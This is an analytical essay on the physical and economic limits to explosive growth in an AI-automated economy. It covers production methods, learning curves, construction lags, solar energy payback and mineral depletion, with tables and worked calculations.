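Old production methods are a more concrete guide, since factories have used them. Binder compares methods from five different years by treating each year's American economy as an island. The 2017 island supplies robots and computers to the others, and the islands can trade goods that have changed little, such as electricity and aluminium. A computer program then picks the sources that allow the fastest growth. Heavy industrial goods tend to come from the oldest islands, where producing a tonne of metal tied up the least machinery.

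The program can't choose only the best parts of a year, so it may miss better combinations. For example, a 1972 aluminium smelter comes with 1972 construction and 1972 law firms. Construction has changed too much to trade between islands, so the exercise can't show whether older ways of building would be faster by themselves.

Binder sorts the 97 comparable goods into three groups by how reliable the comparison is. Comparisons are most reliable for goods measured in physical units and least reliable for goods that depend on price indexes, such as most machinery. The next table shows the main results, all of which include construction time and the cost of robots.

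| Production methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Binder's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12 months | Baseline |
| No premises or services for people | 0.88 | 9 months | High |
| The same, plus better management, shorter-lived capital and more labour | 1.28–1.41 | 6 months | Mixed |
| No premises or services for people, plus older methods for the most comparable goods | 1.12 | 7 months | Fairly high |
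| The same with older methods for all 97 goods, better management and shorter-lived capital | 1.69–1.84 | 5 months | Lower |

The figure of 1.12 is probably the best single estimate of what known methods could achieve. It rests on physical quantities and on methods people have used, although nobody has yet run a 1947 steel mill with robots. The higher rates combine several uncertain gains, so an error in any of them would affect the total.

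All these rates assume today's energy supply. Binder has not recalculated how using up oil and gas would affect growth under the new mix of methods. In the version of the model without construction time, switching to present-day solar farms lengthens the doubling time from 7 months to 17, a larger change than most of the improvements in the table. An economy that used older methods and solar power might therefore grow no faster than Binder's original baseline until solar plants needed less capital.

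Most of these changes give every doubling a one-time speedup. Firms can close their offices only once, and after adopting the best existing method they need a new one to improve further. Robots, however, keep getting cheaper, so firms have a reason to keep shifting the mix toward them. Even so, if the elasticity of substitution is below one, growth approaches a ceiling.

### Miniature machine shops

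An engineer who commented on Binder's third post had made a cruder calculation for a self-copying machine shop and got a much shorter doubling time. A full-sized shop with human staff would take about a year to double. Running it around the clock and using shorter-lived equipment would speed it up, but making everything smaller helped most. With machines a fifth of the normal size, the doubling time fell to about five weeks.

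Small machines copy themselves faster because their moving parts travel shorter distances. If a lathe and the part it is cutting both shrink to a fifth of their size, a cutting tool moving at the same speed crosses the part in a fifth of the time. The lathe and the part both shrink to 1/125 of their original weight, so the lathe makes its own weight in parts five times as fast. Size alone would cut a one-year doubling time to about ten weeks, and the other two changes would have to provide the remaining factor of two (own calculation).

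The engineer named ovens, heat diffusion and electric motors as processes that do not follow this rule. Heat spreads through a small part very quickly, but a small oven has more wall for its volume, so it wastes more heat. Small motors are usually weaker for their weight. The engineer chose a fifth of normal size after considering how shrinking would change all the processes, so making the shop even smaller would not necessarily help.

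To get full-sized goods such as cranes from an economy of tiny lathes, the engineer proposes letting the tiny economy multiply first, then using only a small part of it to build larger machines. If a miniature shop doubled every five weeks, its copies would together weigh as much as one full-sized shop after seven doublings, or about 35 weeks, and would later weigh far more (own calculation). The engineer had not worked out how best to divide production between tiny and full-sized goods.

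Energy is a bigger difficulty. Shrinking a shop does not reduce the energy needed to make a kilogram of steel, and if each kilogram of machinery works five times as fast, it needs about five times as much power. Solar panels can't shrink in the same way, because the power they collect depends on their area. Present-day solar farms would limit the economy to one doubling every 13 months, however quickly the machine shops copied themselves (own calculation). The five-week figure therefore depends on a much better energy supply, as well as on machines that no one has shown to work together at this scale.

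### Needs with and without a substitute

The alternatives differ in how far engineers have tested them, and a few important needs have no faster-learning alternative at all.

| What the economy needs | Alternative | How well tested |
|---|---|---|
| Power during the day | Solar panels | In wide use, but with high capital needs |
| Power at night | Batteries | In wide use for a few hours at a time |
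| Steel, aluminium and similar goods made with less machinery | Older methods with more robots | Used in the past with human workers |
| Halls that crews can put up quickly | Factory-made parts | In use, with little saving in materials |
| Machine tools that copy themselves quickly | Miniature machines | Only in calculations |
| Foundations and load-bearing frames | None that learns quickly | – |
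| Equipment for making advanced chips | None | – |

Foundations are hard to replace because their size depends on the load. A robot factory could leave out the windows and, in a dry climate, perhaps the roof, but a heavy press would still need a thick concrete slab. Lighter machines would need less concrete, which is one more reason to make them smaller.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* considers complex machinery a more plausible limit than mining or smelting, because vehicles, robots and chips need long supply chains and advanced manufacturing. An economy can choose between several sources of electricity, but it has no similar choice for the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. It would have to make those machines cheaper, use fewer of them, or use older kinds of chip.

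## Does learning keep pace when output doubles every year or faster?

Foundations and chip-making machines have no fast-learning substitute, so an automated economy would have to make them cheaper. If their costs fall with cumulative production, rapid growth would reduce them much faster, because builders who used to take 42 years to double their cumulative production would double it every year. But costs may have fallen mostly with time, as science advanced and ideas arrived from other industries. A year of rapid growth might then bring little more progress than a year of slow growth.

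### Output or time

Moore's law originally described chips, but Nagy and colleagues use the name for any cost that falls by a fixed percentage each year. Suppose a good's cumulative production doubles every two years while its cost falls by 10.6% a year. The cost then also falls by 20% with each doubling, so the data fit Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage per doubling, as well as they fit Moore's. The two laws give different forecasts only if the growth rate of cumulative production changes. If cumulative production began to double every month, Wright's law would predict a 93% fall in cost within a year, while Moore's law would still predict 10.6% (own example).

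Nagy and colleagues tested six such laws on their 62 technologies. They fitted each law to the data up to a certain year, then compared its forecasts of later costs with the actual costs. Wright's law was the most accurate, but Moore's law was nearly as accurate. The typical error varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

The two laws did about equally well because almost every technology's cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially. Devendra Sahal had pointed out decades earlier that in this case the exponent b in Wright's law equals the yearly rate of cost decline divided by the yearly growth rate of cumulative production. The measured exponents were very close to this ratio. Nagy and colleagues also tried a law that included both output and time. It fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so poor that they dropped it from the comparison, which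 suggests that the data could not separate the two effects. When Lafond, Bailey and colleagues later tested forecasts for 51 products and technologies, they also found that experience curves often gave much the same results as assuming that costs fall at a steady yearly rate.

The difference matters most for goods whose production has grown slowly. The next table uses yearly changes from earlier sections to show what each doubling would bring if the economy doubled every year (own calculation).

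| Measure | Past change per year | Change per doubling if output drives it | Change per doubling if time drives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of solar panels | −12% | −24% | −12% |
| Inputs per metalworking machine | −1.2% | about −40% | −1.2% |
| Labour per square foot of new houses since 1990 | −0.5% | −19% | −0.5% |
| Inputs per unit of construction, official figures | +0.6% | +26% | +0.6% |

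The two explanations differ by a factor of two for solar panels and by a factor of more than thirty for machine tools and houses. If time drives progress, an economy that doubles every year would have to double about 58 times before machine tools took half as many inputs to make.

Rising costs would also matter less. If reactors became more expensive because safety rules tightened each year, building a thousand of them quickly would not quadruple the cost of each one.

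### American production in the Second World War

Falling costs can also raise production, because people buy more of a good when it gets cheaper. Suppose a good's cost falls by 3% a year for reasons unrelated to production, and by a further 6.7% with each doubling of production. Demand grows by 5% a year, plus 1% for every 1% fall in price. An experience curve fitted to the resulting data would give a learning rate of 26%, almost four times the true one (own calculation, using a model by the economist William Nordhaus).

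Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) reduce both problems in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* by studying American military production during the Second World War. The government ordered weapons mainly to meet military needs, with little regard to price. Production also rose steeply, levelled off and fell instead of growing exponentially. Ford's output of one armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring. The hours of work per car kept falling, which suggests that accumulated experience mattered more than the current scale of production.

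They assembled three data sets and estimated how much of the cost decline was associated with each product's own cumulative output and how much with a monthly trend common to all products. The middle two columns of the table convert their estimates (own calculation).

| Data | Time for experience to double | Fall per doubling of experience, excluding the trend | Trend's share of the decline |
|---|---|---|---|
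| Hours of work per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 3.4 months | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost of 523 military products | 9 months | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, seven branches of the War Department | 20 months | 7% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and the time trend contributed roughly equally. Their results are the best available evidence that producers can keep learning when experience doubles in less than a year. But the learning rates for total cost are low. At 4%, halving a cost takes about 18 doublings of experience, compared with three in Davidson and Hadshar's median case. Labour hours fell much faster, but saving labour would be worth little to an economy run by robots.

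If experience also accounts for only half of the progress in Davidson and Hadshar's median case, halving the cost would take six doublings instead of three. Thirty doublings of the robot stock would then cut the doubling time to about eleven days instead of a few hours, ignoring the time trend (own calculation).

The estimates are uncertain, especially for contract prices. For these, the effect of experience is not statistically significant in the main estimate and disappears when each branch has its own time trend, although the margins of error are wide. Lafond and colleagues also had to guess how much of each product manufacturers had made before the war, and other plausible guesses could raise the trend's share to about 70%. On the other hand, firms might have learned faster if they had had more to gain. Wartime contracts gave them little reason to cut costs, because the government later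 renegotiated prices based on actual production costs.

The wartime trend also reflects more than the passage of time. Total unit costs fell by about 5% a year, much faster than machine makers usually improve in peacetime. The trend includes everything that lowered costs across many products at once, such as new research and better methods passed between firms. An automated economy could speed up much of that too, particularly if AI did the research.

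### Liberty ships

The best-known wartime example of learning is the Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel that American yards built in large numbers with fewer and fewer hours of work per ship. In 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping credited most of the saving to what workers and yards had learned. According to Lafond and colleagues, Peter Thompson collected better data on the yards' equipment and found in 2001 that most of the improvement came from more capital investment. Some of the welded hulls also cracked in service, so the yards may have saved some of the hours by lowering quality.

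Adding cranes to save hours of work might not shorten a self-replicating economy's doubling time. This is another reason to rely on the estimates for total cost rather than hours of work, although total cost still includes wages.

Kazuhiro Mishina's study of Boeing's B-17 bomber plant also casts doubt on cumulative production as the cause. Productivity there stopped rising when production slowed, the opposite of what happened with Ford's armoured car. Lafond and colleagues did not find Mishina's pattern across their larger set of products, so the bomber plant may be an exception.

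Some apparent learning may also come from newer machines. When Byong-Hyong Bahk and Michael Gort studied individual plants, the effect of calendar time disappeared or even reversed once they accounted for the age of each plant's capital. That would help a fast-growing economy. If its capital stock doubled every year, half of it would be less than a year old, so any improvement in new machines would soon reach most of its factories.

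### Learning that arrives late

Producers learn from a factory only after they have built it, run it and measured the results. If this takes a year, they design each new factory using experience that is a year out of date. At a learning rate of 21%, when production doubles every two years, they are half a doubling behind and costs are 12% higher than the ordinary experience curve predicts. When production doubles every month, they are twelve doublings behind and costs are sixteen times as high as the curve predicts (own calculation).

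The historical record can't rule out a delay of this length. Nagy and colleagues tested a version of Wright's law with a one-year lag, and it forecast costs about as well as the ordinary version, because a year's delay makes little difference to the forecasts at the growth rates in their data.

In the earlier model in which all capital follows one experience curve, the capital stock becomes infinite after 4.3 years in Davidson and Hadshar's median case. With a one-year delay in learning, growth still speeds up, but the stock never becomes infinite. After 4.3 years it is doubling about every five months (own calculation). A fixed delay has much the same effect as time-driven learning, because the economy can't use the lessons from what it builds until a year later, however much it builds. Better measurement and simulation could shorten the delay, but someone would still have to build and run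 the first example of a new design.

### Construction lags

A construction lag is the time between committing resources to a capital good and the start of its useful output. It slows growth even if nobody learns anything. Suppose existing capital can start new capital at a yearly rate a, and each new unit takes a fixed time to enter service. By the time this year's projects are finished, the stock has grown, so they add a smaller percentage to it. The growth rate g is then:

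g = a × e^(−g × lag)

With no lag, the growth rate g equals a. With a = 0.79, Binder's baseline, a half-year lag reduces growth to 0.59 a year. If capital becomes ten times cheaper, a rises to 7.9, but growth only quadruples, to about 2.4 a year. The next table shows how long the economy takes to double as capital gets cheaper with the lag unchanged (own calculation).

| Cost of capital | No lag | Three-month lag | Six-month lag |
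|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 10.5 months | 12.4 months | 14.1 months |
| One tenth | 32 days | 75 days | 106 days |
| One hundredth | 3 days | 29 days | 47 days |
| One thousandth | 8 hours | 16 days | 28 days |

Every doubling time that capital spends under construction halves the growth rate it can support. To double every month with a six-month lag, the economy must start building new capital 64 times as fast as its capital stock grows. To double every week, it must do so about 67 million times as fast. So cheaper production can't bring doubling times down to days unless building times also fall.

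Fruit flies, Davidson and Hadshar's example of fast replication, show how far high output can make up for a lag. A fly takes about ten days to develop from egg to adult, but a population can double in two or three days because each female lays hundreds of eggs. To do the same, a robot factory would have to produce many times its own value before its first copy opened.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* puts separate lags for structures and equipment into the full input-output model. The table shows the resulting annual growth rates when plants run at emergency use.

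| Lag for equipment | No lag for structures | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 3 months | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 6 months | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

With a lag of half a year for both equipment and structures, the model gives 0.58, almost the same as the simple formula gives. Equipment lags matter as much as structure lags because the two kinds of capital have about equal weight in the fastest-growing economy.

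Each lag is an average over everything that goes into a project, from the foundations poured at the start to the machines installed just before opening, so it is only about half the construction time. Tesla's Shanghai factory took 168 days to build, so its average lag was a little under three months. An ordinary factory that takes one to two years to build has a lag of six months to a year, which would lower Binder's growth rate to between 0.60 and 0.68 if equipment arrived without delay.

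None of this would prevent explosive growth. With a = 0.79 and all output reinvested, growth would fall below 30% a year only if the average lag for all capital exceeded four years (own calculation). Erdil and Besiroglu reached a similar conclusion about investment delays.

### How short the lags could become

Lags would matter much more after large falls in cost. Binder assumes that AI could cut construction times to the shortest anyone has demonstrated, but not below the time needed for physical processes such as the hardening of concrete.

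Making the goods takes time too. By Binder's estimates, a batch of steel now takes about three days, aluminium and cement a week, advanced chips 90 days, and an aircraft's body nine to twelve months. Precast concrete parts need two weeks to cure. Binder assumes that AI could cut most factory production times to a third, but leaves the curing time for concrete unchanged. Advanced chips would still take a month. Nobody knows how much engineers could shorten these times if every day of delay were very expensive. They might choose faster-setting materials, or bolt a frame together so that it needs less concrete.

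Mines are among the slowest projects. In the online discussion of Davidson and Hadshar's note, a critic said that a mine typically takes more than ten years to go from exploration to a feasibility study, 1.8 years for planning and permits, and 2.6 years for construction. Davidson asked how much of this time was due to bureaucracy and how much faster robots could go if they worked day and night with ten times the budget.

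With annual doubling, starting eight times as many mines every three years would keep up, as Davidson argued, but this becomes very expensive at shorter doubling times because resources tied up in an unfinished mine could have been multiplying elsewhere. If builders spread their spending evenly over three years, the delay multiplies the effective cost of a mine by 3.4 when the economy doubles every year, by 15 when it doubles every six months, and by nearly 500 when it doubles every three months (own calculation). *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts mining at roughly 4% of the supply chain for investment. At that share, mines would cost the equivalent of 13% of the original cost of copying the economy with annual doubling, 61% with six-month doubling, and almost twenty times that cost with three-month doubling. Mines that take three years to build would become a serious limit on growth at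 a doubling time somewhere between six months and three months.

Investors would also have to start those mines for an economy eight times as large as the existing one. If they doubted the growth would come, as makers of gas turbines have doubted recent demand, they would build too few mines, causing a shortage three years later. More accurate forecasts or government guarantees could reduce this problem, but a simple growth formula leaves it out.

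### Starting from today's economy

Even without long lags, the present economy would need several years to reach the mix of industries that grows fastest. Binder models this shift with 71 industries and a planner who decides at each moment how much capacity to use and where to invest, while household consumption stays at its present level.

Machinery and metal production double within months in this model, because they start small relative to what a fast-growing economy needs. Construction takes longer, and utilities, mainly electricity supply, take longest because they are already a large part of the economy and need a lot of capital to expand. Binder uses utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size.

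| Conditions | Years until utilities double | Years until they quadruple |
|---|---|---|
| Current operating hours, no lags | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Emergency use, no lags | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Emergency use, half-year lag, at most half of output saved | 4.3 | 6.6 |

Saving more than about 70% of output hardly helps at first, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand fast enough to use the extra savings. Stripping existing buildings and machines for parts saves a few months at most, because most of them, such as blocks of flats, still serve households and would be of little use to a robot factory.

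The last row is the most realistic of the three, though it still assumes that automation is complete from the first day and that investors immediately know what to build. But the economy might already have shifted towards machinery and power before full automation, which would shorten the first doubling.

According to a comment on *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit on economic growth?*, China's electricity production grew by about 14.2% a year from 2004 to 2007. At that rate, it would double in a little over five years. A first doubling in 4.3 years requires growth of about 17.5% a year, only somewhat faster than China's. The second, in 2.3 years, requires about 35% a year (own calculation), far above China's rate.

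The slow start also leaves a few years for costs to fall through progress that comes with time. If the first doubling took 4.3 years and the cost of capital fell by 5% a year, as in the wartime trend for unit costs, it would be about a fifth lower by the end of that doubling. At 1% a year, which is closer to the peacetime record of machine makers, it would be only about 4% lower (own calculation).

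## How much further can the cost of slow-learning capital fall?

Even if builders and machine makers learned as much from each doubling of production as robot makers do, they would have far fewer doublings left, because they have already produced so much. A product also can't cost less than the materials and energy that go into it, and some of those materials will take more capital to mine as the best deposits run out.

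### The doublings that remain

About sixteen of the thirty doublings that Davidson and Hadshar foresee for robots would only make robots as numerous as people (own calculation). During that phase, robots are catching up with the existing economy. After that, more robots need more factories, power plants and roads, and energy limits how far they can all grow.

Davidson and Hadshar allow for energy use to grow by three to four orders of magnitude, or 10 to 13 doublings. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that solar power on earth could supply about 3,000 times the energy the economy captures now, which is within this range. The lower end seems more realistic, because the world uses roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts and a ten-thousandfold increase would take all the sunlight that reaches the planet. The 5% of sunlight assigned to robots in the original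 calculation is only about 500 times present energy use, or nine doublings (own calculation).

The table shows how far the doubling time would fall from one year (own calculation). The last row uses the wartime estimate for total unit costs.

| Fall in cost per doubling | After 10 doublings (thousandfold growth) | After 13 doublings (ten-thousandfold) | After 30 doublings, as for robots |
|---|---|---|---|
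| 21% (cost halves every 3 doublings) | 5 weeks | 17 days | 9 hours |
| 13% (every 5) | 3 months | 8 weeks | 6 days |
| 7% (every 10) | 6 months | 5 months | 46 days |
| 4% (every 17) | 8 months | 7 months | 3.5 months |

The calculation ignores construction lags and assumes that all capital follows one experience curve, that energy use grows in proportion to capital, and that cumulative production doubles whenever the stock does. The energy assumption may be too strict, since halving the energy each unit of capital uses would allow one more doubling of the stock. The production assumption overstates how much cumulative production grows in old industries. If half of everything they ever built has worn out, a thousandfold increase in the stock raises cumulative production only 500-fold, which is nine doublings instead of ten.

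Davidson and Hadshar similarly argue, about robots, that the closer the world is to its limit when the explosion starts, the less time growth has to accelerate and the lower its top speed. Capital in general starts much closer to the limit than robots do. At Davidson and Hadshar's median learning rate, it would still reach doubling times of a few weeks. That is about as fast as rats, which can double their numbers in six weeks. They offer rats as a more cautious comparison than fruit flies.

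Growth could continue in space. Forethought estimates that solar power elsewhere in the solar system could raise energy capture another billionfold, enough for thirty more doublings. But Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to slow near the earth's limit until the economy can expand into space.

A given amount of new production also lowers costs less for a mature technology than for a new one (*FTT:Power*, 2012, a model of the world's electricity sector). A million more humanoids would double cumulative production about three and a half times, while a million more American homes would be a hundredth of a doubling (own calculation).

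### Learning in mature technologies

Each remaining doubling might also save less than the one before. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) describes such a slowdown in projections for electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Their fast-learning components become cheap first, so the slow-learning ones make up a growing share of the cost. The same would happen to the solar plant in the earlier example, where half the cost falls by 20% per doubling and half by 5%. The whole plant's learning rate would fall from 12.5% to 7.6% after nine doublings (own calculation).

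In practice, the saving per doubling, or learning rate, has often risen as technologies age. In *The paradox of faster learning and slower cost reduction as technologies mature*, Wang, Jakhmola and colleagues compare the same technologies at three stages: an early formative stage, a period of accelerating growth and a period of steady growth. Learning rates rose in 35 of 49 cases when growth began to accelerate, and in 10 of 17, only slightly more than half, when it became steady. The yearly fall in cost sped up less often, in 25 of 51 cases at the first transition and 6 of 19 at the second.

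If experience drives costs down, each doubling of output still cuts costs substantially in mature industries, and their costs have fallen slowly recently because doublings take so long. Their costs would then fall faster in an economy that doubles every year. But the same pattern would appear if costs fell with time rather than experience. Suppose a cost falls by 5% a year regardless of output (own example). The measured learning rate, which is the fall in cost per doubling of output, is 5% while production doubles every year and 19% once a doubling takes four years. If production began to double every year again, the learning rate would drop back to 5%.

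By contrast, an older paper, *Technical Change Theory and Learning Curves*, finds that both emerging and mature energy technologies respond slowly to research and added capacity, while those in between respond quickly. But it compares different technologies, so the mature ones may learn slowly because of their design rather than their age. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by following the same technology over time, so their result is better evidence of how maturity affects learning. It gives little reason to expect learning to stop in old industries, but it can't show that ten more doublings would bring as much learning as the last few.

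### Materials and energy

The price of fuel can set a floor on the cost of electricity, as it does for coal power. Coal plants slowly became cheaper with experience, but the price of coal has gone up and down over the decades without a lasting fall. Suppose a unit of electricity costs 10 cents, of which 4 pay for the plant and 6 for the coal. Halving the plant's cost three times would bring the total down to 6.5 cents, and even a free plant would leave it at 6 (own example).

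The cost of mining coal depends heavily on where the coal is. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, coal costs $11 a short ton to produce in surface mines in the Powder River Basin of Wyoming and Montana, but more than $60 in underground mines in Appalachia. Miners in the Powder River Basin produce twelve times as much coal per hour as those in the Appalachian mines. Costs roughly double as depth increases from 200 to 1,000 metres, and Chinese mines, already 600 metres deep on average, get 15 metres deeper each year.

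In a self-replicating economy, the minimum dollar cost of capital can still fall, because the mines and steel mills that supply the materials are also capital and may get cheaper. But physical minimums, such as the energy needed to make a metal, are fixed. Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity. Separating the metal from oxygen requires at least 8.6 megawatt-hours from all sources together (own calculation from the heat of formation of aluminium oxide), so better smelters could at most roughly halve their energy use.

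Even solar panels, the standard example of fast learning, contain parts that have changed much less than the rest. Makers used 16 grams of silicon per watt in 2004 and about 2 in 2024, according to *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth 2025). But silicon makes up less than 3% of a panel's weight. Glass accounts for two-thirds and the aluminium frame for another 13%. The amount of both depends mainly on the panel's area, so a panel that converts more of the light falling on it needs less of them per watt. Commercial silicon panels have gone from about 17% efficiency to just under 25% in ten years, according to the report's 2026 edition, which cuts the glass per watt by about a third. A newer type of cell with a second light-absorbing layer could reach up to 35% in the laboratory, which would save another 29% (own calculation). To save more than that, makers would have to use thinner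 glass or give up the frame.

### Energy payback

A solar panel's energy payback time is how long it takes to generate as much energy as its makers used to produce it. Philipps and Warmuth put this at about one year. For panels made in Europe, it ranges from 0.9 years when installed in southern Europe to 1.1 years in the north.

In the online discussion of Davidson and Hadshar's note, one reader argued that energy payback time sets a hard limit on growth. A solar-powered factory has to make all the panels its copy will need, so it can't copy itself until its own panels have generated as much energy as it took to make them. The reader cited payback times of one to four years for solar panels and about half a year for wind turbines in north-eastern Brazil. The factory would also need energy storage, because smelters and chip factories can't shut down for long, and the reader expected a full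 copy to take years.

*Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit on economic growth?* uses the same one-year figure to make the opposite point. If solar panels were the only source of electricity and the economy stayed as dependent on electricity as it is now, growth could not exceed 100% a year, but this limit is far above the 30% that counts as explosive.

Both treat the payback time as the doubling time, which is not quite right. New panels generate power as soon as they are ready, so if the payback time were one year and all the electricity went into making more panels, the stock would double every eight months. But an economy also needs electricity for everything else. If half of it went into making panels, the stock would double every 17 months (own calculation).

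The one-year figure is also too optimistic for an economy that runs entirely on solar power. Philipps and Warmuth count a unit of solar electricity as nearly three units of fuel, because a conventional power plant would burn about that much to produce it. This makes sense for the electricity that panel factories use, but not for the heat that glassmakers need, because switching to an electric furnace saves far less than two-thirds of the energy. If half the energy used to make a panel were heat, and electricity replaced that fuel one for one, the payback time would be about 1.9 years (own example). *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates 1.57 years for present-day solar farms, which lies between the two figures.

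Another reader replied that nothing in physics prevents a payback time of a day or two instead of a year. Duckweed, a small floating plant, runs on sunlight and doubles within days. The first reader mostly agreed. Since panels are already fairly close to their maximum efficiency, most of the improvement would have to come from using less energy to make each one. The reader expected this to stop when panels became too fragile to survive a windstorm.

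Duckweed shows that fast solar-powered copying is possible, but present solar panels could not copy themselves nearly as fast. Smelting the aluminium for a panel's frame takes about 22 kilowatt-hours per square metre, and a 24% efficient panel in a sunny place needs 25 days to generate that much (own calculation). A frameless panel would avoid this energy use, but making the glass would still take energy.

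Philipps and Warmuth find that, over 24 years, the payback time of solar panels has fallen by 15.7% and their price by about 26% with each doubling of production. Covering 5% of the earth's surface with panels would take between eleven and twelve more doublings. At the same rate of learning, the payback time would then fall to about seven weeks (own calculation). Reducing it to days would require a new design, such as the short-lived system that Binder describes.

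### Depletion

The earlier growth rates for costlier mining covered all mines and oil wells together. The next table shows the maximum growth rate in *The AI Industrial Explosion* when only one kind of mine or well needs more capital per unit of output. Before any such increase, the rate is 0.79 a year.

| Where capital needs rise | Twice as much | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
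| Oil and gas | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Coal | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

Metals have little effect because all mining is only about 1% of output, as Binder notes. Even if copper mines needed twenty times as much capital, growth would fall by only a twentieth.

Binder estimates how much the capital needs of metal mines will rise by assuming that they are inversely proportional to the metal content of the ore, since half the content means twice as much rock to process. Studies of the energy used in mining find both weaker and stronger relationships. The next table shows the resulting multiples of capital needs as the economy grows. The last column gives the learning rate miners would need to keep costs level until the economy has grown tenfold, assuming that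 total extraction grows in step with the economy (own calculation).

| Metal | Economy twice as large | 5 times | 10 times | Learning rate needed to offset the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron, aluminium | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 10% |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 30% |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 34% |
| Dysprosium, for magnets | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 44% |

Iron is by far the most important of these materials, because a fast-growing economy consists largely of steel. The worst iron ores that miners now use contain about half as much iron as the best. Copper is harder to supply, and its ore has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to 0.5% today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the capital stock would require mining nearly as much copper as has ever been mined. Below about 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate grains that mills can sort out. Its atoms are scattered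 through ordinary rock, and extracting them would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. It conducts 61% as well as copper for the same cross-sectional area but has a third of the density, so an aluminium cable carrying the same current needs 1.6 times the area and weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors and transformers wound with it are about 1.3 times as large as those wound with copper. Smelting energy, rather than ore, limits the supply of aluminium, so using it to relieve a copper shortage increases demand for power.

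Some specialised metals have worse substitutes. Magnets without rare earths such as dysprosium store about a tenth as much magnetic energy. One reader of Binder's series roughly estimated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the whole economy produces. Electronics makers would use less gold long before costs rose that high, but nobody in the discussion had worked out how little they could use.

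Oil would run out first. *The AI Industrial Explosion* says in its main text that building an economy four times the present size would largely exhaust it, but an appendix puts the limit at about twice the present size. Binder's figures for the remaining oil and for the oil needed to build each copy of the capital stock imply a limit of 2.5 to 3 times the present size, or less than two doublings (own calculation). A reader objected that firms already turn coal and gas into liquid fuel on a commercial scale, and Binder agreed that the limit applies only to today's production methods.

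These estimates stop at tenfold growth, a little over three doublings, while the energy limit allows ten doublings or more. Known and undiscovered copper resources would support an economy only seven or eight times as large as today's if it used as much copper per unit of output. Iron ore resources of 800 billion tonnes would last 320 years at the present rate of extraction, but an economy a thousand times as large would use them up in four months (own calculation). It would then have to mine ordinary rock, which contains about 5% iron, roughly a tenth as much as good ore.

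By Binder's rule, iron mines would then need about ten times as much capital. In the table of growth rates, a tenfold rise in the capital needed to mine iron and other ores adds about five weeks to the doubling time. This makes little difference if the economy takes eleven months to double. But if everything else had become cheap enough for the economy to double in five weeks, the extra mining capital would make each doubling take twice as long, unless mining equipment had also become cheaper (own calculation).
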